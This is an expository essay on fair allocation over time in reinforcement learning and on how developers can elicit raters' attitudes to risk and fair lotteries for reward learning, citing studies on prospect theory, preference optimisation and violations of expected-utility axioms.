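A policy must remember past results to do well on an objective that counts them. Suppose a supplier sends the first of two doses to Ana or Ben at random, and the system allocates the second. A policy that has no record of who got the first dose has an expected Nash welfare of 1/2, whichever patient it chooses. A policy with memory can give the second dose to the other patient and score 1. Fan and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of people. With ten people, a policy without memory scores at most 0.1, compared with 1 for a policy with memory.

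Their method keeps a running total of each person's returns, as QFair does. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) warns that remembering every past allocation in full can become infeasible in long-running systems, and proposes giving allocations less weight as they age.

A policy needs less memory of the past to maximize the welfare of expected returns. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a policy that depends only on the current situation can be optimal for the generalized Gini function. The description of that situation must include everything that matters. If the clinic tosses a physical coin, for example, the description must include whether the toss has happened and who won.

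A running total of returns doesn't record whether the coin has been tossed. After the coin lands for Ben but before he receives the dose, both patients' totals are still zero, as they were before the toss. A policy whose only inputs are those totals and the dose on the shelf would toss again, and could keep tossing forever.

Alamdari and colleagues describe a general way to add the missing information. The developer specifies a set of memory states, a starting state and a rule for updating the memory. The clinic needs three states: "no draw yet", "Ana won" and "Ben won". The policy tosses a coin in the first state and treats the winner in the other two, and the memory resets once someone receives the dose.

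Researchers tested memory on a simulated doughnut shop with five customers. The shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and a doughnut goes to waste if the server offers it to someone who isn't at the counter. Their method remembers how many doughnuts each customer has had. After each step, it generates extra training examples by working out how the same step would have turned out with different counts. It achieved higher Nash welfare than other learning methods, including a neural network that had to learn for itself what to remember. The experiment shows that memory helps a system share benefits over time, but it didn't include random draws.

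A policy with memory can honor a coin toss, but the training method also has to score the whole run from the start. If it recalculated the welfare of expected returns after Ben won, treating him would score 0 and tossing again would score 0.5, which is the same problem the clinic had when it reconsidered halfway through. When the whole run is scored from the start, honoring the first toss scores 0.5. A policy that tosses once more if Ben wins scores only 0.43, because it raises Ana's chance to 3/4.

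The changing rewards handle this correctly as long as the developer calculates the slopes for the whole run. At even chances, treating either patient earns the same reward, so tossing again gains nothing, and even a small penalty for delay makes tossing again worse than treating Ben. But the objective doesn't require the system to follow the public coin. A system that ignored the coin and secretly chose Ana or Ben with equal probability would get the same score, because the score depends only on each person's chance. If raters also want patients to be able to see that the draw was fair, the developer has to reward that separately.

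## Asking raters about lotteries and whole policies

An objective that scores people's chances needs a number like Elif's $k$, which measures how much a fair chance matters to her. An objective that suits Dev needs his break-even chance. A developer who wants either number has to ask raters about gambles, because comparisons of sure outcomes provide neither.

### A sure answer or a gamble

The three answers about medicine were useless ($x$), sound ($y$) and excellent ($z$). The developer can show a rater all three, then ask whether they would rather use a system that always gives $y$ or one that gives $z$ 80% of the time and $x$ otherwise. If $x$ has a utility of 0 and $z$ has a utility of 1, a rater who picks the first system, like Dev, gives $y$ a utility above 0.8, and a rater who picks the second, like Carla, gives it a utility below 0.8.

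The developer then changes the 80% and asks again. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so five answers narrow the utility of $y$ to a range about 0.03 wide. In practice this takes more questions, because raters waver near their break-even point.

This procedure measures one outcome, and nobody can repeat it for every text a chatbot might write. A developer could instead use the exponential curve that fitted Dev's choices to convert all the learned rewards. According to the curve, Dev's break-even chance for a fourth answer with a learned reward of 1 would be about 0.65. If he requires 0.8, the curve is wrong and the developer has to measure more outcomes.

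Developers could also ask raters to put a value on each lottery instead of choosing between two. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares the share of people who choose the safer of two lotteries with the share whose valuations favor it. These shares can differ when answers are noisy, so developers shouldn't treat the two formats as interchangeable.

### An outright gift or a fair draw

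In the clinic example, the developer can ask raters to compare a fair coin toss for the dose with giving it outright to Ana, and then with giving it outright to Ben.

| Toss or Ana? | Toss or Ben? | What strict preferences would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | Toss | The rater values a fair chance and violates independence |
| Ana | Toss | The rater prefers Ana, which independence allows |
| Toss | Ben | The rater prefers Ben, which independence allows |
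| Ana | Ben | The rater dislikes leaving it to chance and violates independence |

A rater who is indifferent and answers at random has a 25% chance of landing in each row. The developer can rule this out by attaching a small penalty to the toss, as in the proposed test for language models.

The largest acceptable cost also reveals $k$. Suppose the toss reduces the winner's benefit from 1 to $1-c$. Under the formula that represents Elif, the toss is worth $(1-c) + k(1-c)^2$ and an outright gift is worth 1. She is indifferent when

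$$k = \frac{c}{(1-c)^2}.$$

If Elif would give up at most 5% of the benefit, $k$ is about 0.055.

These answers are useful only if the reward or the objective also takes the patients' chances into account.

### Simulated raters and a robot among pedestrians

A robot's action can end well or badly depending on what the people around it do, so raters could compare actions by their spread of results. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung and colleagues simulated a robot with seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left, in corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces. They ran each action 50 times in each scene and recorded five features of every run: the robot's smallest distance from a pedestrian, how far it made people swerve, its progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. Each comparison was between all 50 results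 of one action and all 50 of another.

The raters were computer programs. Some maximized expected utility, with Bradley–Terry noise in their answers. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, a modification of expected utility theory that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people choose under risk.

The first change is a value function, which measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point:

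$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & x \geq 0, \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\eta} & x < 0. \end{cases}$$

Exponents below 1 make each extra unit of gain or loss matter less than the one before. A $\lambda$ above 1 makes losses matter more than gains. Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\lambda$ at 2.25, which means that losing one unit matters 2.25 times as much as gaining one.

The second change is a weighting function, which distorts probabilities. Tung and colleagues used

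$$w(p) = \exp\!\big(-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}\big).$$

When $\gamma = 0.5$, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 12%, a 50% chance about 43% and a 99% chance about 90%. The theory ranks losses from the worst and gains from the best. The first outcome in each ranking gets a weight of $w$ of its own probability. Each later outcome gets the amount by which $w$ rises when we add its probability to the total for the outcomes before it.

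Suppose a collision is valued at −10 points, and the robot can avoid a 1% chance of one by waiting. The expected loss from not waiting is 0.1 points. But with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.8$, the more risk-sensitive of the study's two settings, a rater would accept a delay that loses up to 0.68 points. A learner that assumes expected utility can fit this only by valuing a collision at −68. If the chance of a collision were 20%, that learner would make the robot accept a delay that loses up to 13.7 points, although the rater would accept a loss of only about 2.

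Tung and colleagues trained one learner that assumed expected utility and another that estimated the feature weights and the prospect-theory parameters together. They measured each learner's regret in new scenes, which is how much worse its chosen action was than the best action by the simulated rater's own standard. The expected-utility learner had the lowest regret when raters maximized expected utility. When raters followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily with more data, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher.

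The experiment had no human subjects, and each learner did best when the answers came from a formula like its own. It therefore shows that a learner does worse with a wrong assumption about raters, but not which assumption fits people. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) did study people, and found that prospect theory predicted their risky choices better than a model of people as noisy but rational. A person can take \$100 for certain over an 80% chance of \$130, which averages only \$104, and still satisfy all four axioms, so the paper goes too far in calling that choice suboptimal.

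Prospect theory could help a developer represent someone who overweights rare disasters, but it can't represent Elif because, like risk-sensitive objectives, it ranks the toss as equal to both outright choices.

### Comparing whole driving policies

People can also judge entire policies. In the driving study by Bhatia and colleagues, 50 people on Mechanical Turk compared all ten pairs of five policies. They watched recordings of a simulated car on an empty road, among cones and in traffic. For each pair, they said which policy was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide, and which they would choose to ride with. A cautious policy beat each of the others overall. It also won under all nine sets of weights the study used to combine the five criteria into one score.

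They then looked for mixtures that came close to minimum standards on every criterion. One set of standards required at least 25% of the vote on each criterion, and at least 90% on aggressiveness and collision risk added together. The resulting mixture put 65% weight on an opportunistic policy and 31% on the cautious one. Other standards led to a mixture with substantial weight on all five policies.

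In the second round, 41 people compared the mixtures with the original policies. If votes were linear, averaging the first-round votes would predict the results. The table compares those predictions with the share of people who favored each mixture over the cautious policy.

| Question | Mostly opportunistic mixture, predicted | Actual | Five-policy mixture, predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
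| Overall preference | 42% | 66% | 40% | 29% |
| Less aggressive | 45% | 66% | 44% | 22% |
| More predictable | 44% | 61% | 45% | 32% |
| Quicker | 43% | 44% | 47% | 76% |
| More conservative | 44% | 71% | 44% | 20% |
| Lower collision risk | 45% | 59% | 44% | 32% |

Linear predictions were often inaccurate even within single criteria, where Bhatia and colleagues had assumed linearity. With 41 people, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and six of the ten predictions for separate criteria missed by more than that. The simpler judgments helped the researchers find a mixture that most people liked, but didn't reliably predict how people would judge a mixture.

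These misses don't measure attitudes to chance, because the car switched policies during a drive. A better test would draw one policy at the start of each drive and show people several drives.

### Several answers to the same prompt

For a chatbot, the equivalent is to show raters several answers to one prompt. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) gives the example of asking a model for a random digit. Nobody prefers 3 to 5, but people can still prefer one set of answers to another.

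This could reveal a policy's hidden sampling. Suppose raters see two independent answers to the clinic's form, and Elif prefers a pair that names both patients to a pair that names one patient twice. The developer gives a mixed pair a score of $1 + 2k$ and any other pair a score of 1. If the policy names Ana with probability $q$, the average score is

$$1 + 2k \times 2q(1-q) = 1 + 4k\,q(1-q),$$

which is exactly the value Elif places on the policy. The even split now ranks first, and no rater has had to think about a probability.

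For this to work, the reward model must score each pair as a whole. The 2024 method extends DPO by averaging separate scores for each answer, so it cannot capture a preference for an even split. If raters prefer mixed pairs over all-Ana pairs as often as over all-Ben pairs, the two kinds of comparison cancel out, and the best policy keeps the reference policy's odds.

It can also overshoot. A reference policy that favors Ana 80 to 20 produces 16 all-Ana pairs for every all-Ben pair. If the developer builds the comparisons from those pairs and $\beta = 1$, the best policy names Ben 64 times as often as Ana.

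### Learning utilities from clicks

Some systems could learn people's attitudes to risk from choices they already make. *IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) describes a method for recommending products with uncertain outcomes, such as stocks. The method treats the order in which a user clicks on products as a ranking of lotteries, then changes its estimate of the user's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility only as much as needed to fit each new ranking.

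The test used a simulated risk-averse user and 463 stocks from the S&P 500. Each of the 580 interactions showed the user eight stocks and their returns over the previous 24 months. On average, the method's top eight stocks were about one place away from their positions in the user's true ranking, or about two places away when half of the click sequences contained an error. Ranking stocks by average return put its top eight about 47 places away.

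The learned utility applies to returns, so it also applies to stocks the user has never seen. Text has no comparable scale, so a chatbot developer would have to construct one.

The simulated user is also designed to maximize expected utility. When no utility function fits a real user's clicks, the method treats the conflict as response error, so it would treat a preference like Elif's as noise.

### Questions that can detect a violation

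A developer might look for such preferences by checking a list of answers against the axioms. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, show that this check can miss them, because a finite set of lottery choices can satisfy all four axioms and still fit no expected utility function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes a known preference between every pair of lotteries, but a short list of answers may contain no choices to which the axioms apply.

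In the clinic example, suppose a rater strictly prefers the toss both to choosing Ana and to choosing Ben. Independence links two comparisons only if we can get one from the other by mixing both options with the same third lottery. That isn't possible here, so the two answers don't directly break the axiom. But no utility function fits them, because the toss's expected utility is an average of the other two utilities and can't exceed both.

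Lim and Strzalecki close this gap with an axiom they call strong independence, which concerns how probabilities change between options. Moving from "Ana outright" to the toss shifts half of the probability from Ana to Ben, and moving from the toss to "Ben outright" shifts the other half. Under strong independence, someone who likes the first move must like the second, so a rater who prefers the toss to "Ana outright" must also prefer "Ben outright" to the toss.

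Longer lists are easier to check by testing directly whether any utility function fits. For each answer, the test subtracts the rejected lottery's probabilities from the chosen lottery's. Peter Fishburn showed in 1975 that a utility function fits exactly when no weighted average of these differences is zero. In the clinic example, the differences $\tfrac12 B - \tfrac12 A$ and $\tfrac12 A - \tfrac12 B$ average to zero, so no utility function fits.

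To test independence, a chatbot developer also has to reuse outcomes across questions. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws prizes at random from a continuous range, the answers will fit some expected utility function with probability one, whatever people choose. They found no violations in choices13k, a dataset of this kind with thousands of participants. A developer who wrote new texts for every lottery question would have the same problem, because each text's utility could be set to fit the one answer involving it.

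Random errors can also look like violations, as they can in the common-ratio test, where the second choice has a smaller gap in expected utility. Lim and Strzalecki avoid this by changing the first choice, so that the two are:

- \$3,000 for certain, or a 75% chance of \$3,000, a 20% chance of \$4,000 and a 5% chance of nothing.
- A 25% chance of \$3,000, or a 20% chance of \$4,000.

In both questions, switching from the first option to the second lowers the chance of \$3,000 by 25 percentage points, raises the chance of \$4,000 by 20 points and raises the chance of nothing by 5 points. The gap in expected utility is therefore the same, and so is the expected rate of error. If people choose the \$4,000 option much more often in one question than in the other, this kind of noise can't explain the difference.

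### Mistakes or values

A consistent violation may still be a mistake. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of \$25, and riskless versions of them, such as 10% of \$25 for certain. People showed the patterns of prospect theory in both, often equally strongly. Oprea concluded that much of this behavior comes from the difficulty of the task rather than from attitudes to risk.

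Banki and colleagues (2025) replied in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* that the similarity came from the 75% of subjects who made errors on comprehension questions. Oprea answered that the other subjects' valuations were skewed in similar ways, and that Banki and colleagues had overestimated how many people were confused.

This dispute matters when a rater seems to overweight a 1% risk of collision. It matters much less for the coin toss, because misjudging a 50% chance would not explain preferring a lottery between two equally good results to either one outright. If that preference is a mistake, the rater must be wrong about whether a lost chance has any value.

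Repeating the questions is one way to look for mistakes. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports that significantly fewer people violated independence in the last round of an experiment than in the first, though participants learned to satisfy this axiom relatively slowly.

A more direct approach is to explain the axiom to people and ask whether they accept it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested six axioms on 110 people, mostly students. They used colored circles to explain each axiom as a rule, then asked people whether they wanted the rule to choose for them. For independence, 83% said yes, and 14% accepted a rule requiring the opposite. But 75% of those who accepted independence then violated it in their own choices.

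Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people these conflicts and let them change the rule, the choices, both or neither. Across all six axioms, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule but kept their choices in 13%, and changed neither in 37%.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and got nearly the opposite result. They dropped the deliberately unappealing rules, whose presence may have made the real axioms look better by comparison. They chose lotteries where people might have a reason to violate an axiom, such as avoiding regret. They also let every participant revise any choice, whether or not it conflicted with a rule.

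Herweg and colleagues studied 237 people and found that about 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional and 30% were mistakes. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, with unclear cases excluded in the same way, about 78% were mistakes. The comparison isn't exact, because Herweg and colleagues tested a narrower condition called branch independence, which says that changing a result common to both lotteries shouldn't change the choice between them. Only 40% of their subjects wanted to follow it.

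The way experimenters explain an axiom therefore probably affects how many people accept it. A developer who asks raters about the clinic should tell them both that one patient goes untreated even after a fair toss and that choosing outright leaves one patient with no chance. All raters should then be able to revise their answers, including those who never preferred the toss.

### Copying, correcting or overriding an answer

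A developer who has these answers still has to decide whether to follow them. In Tung and colleagues' simulation, regret is measured using the rater's distorted probabilities, so a learner scores better by copying them. But if the learner estimates the value of a collision separately from the probability weights, the developer can also correct the answer by keeping the −10 and using the true 1% chance. The robot then waits only if the penalty for the delay is less than 0.1 points.

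Correcting the rater's answer makes sense if the rater misjudged how often collisions happen. The developer can check by explaining that 1% means about 100 collisions in 10,000 trips and asking again. If the rater still wants the robot to wait, the answer may express a real dread of collisions, and replacing the weights would discard that dread.

Kwon and colleagues use prospect theory for a different task, helping robots predict what their human partners will do. A robot working beside a nervous person should predict nervous choices, but it doesn't follow that it should rank its own actions by the same weights.

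The preference for a coin toss doesn't rest on misjudged odds, so a developer who removes it has to claim that Ana's lost chance is worth nothing, which philosophers dispute. The developer therefore has good reason to copy the preference if raters keep it after a balanced explanation. If raters leave their answers in conflict with a rule they accept, as many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did, the developer has less evidence and shouldn't count them firmly on either side.

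A developer may sometimes have to override even the raters' considered answers. If a hospital's rules give the dose to the sicker patient, the system should follow them even if outside raters would prefer a coin toss. The developer should then attribute the decision to the hospital's rules, not to the raters' preferences.
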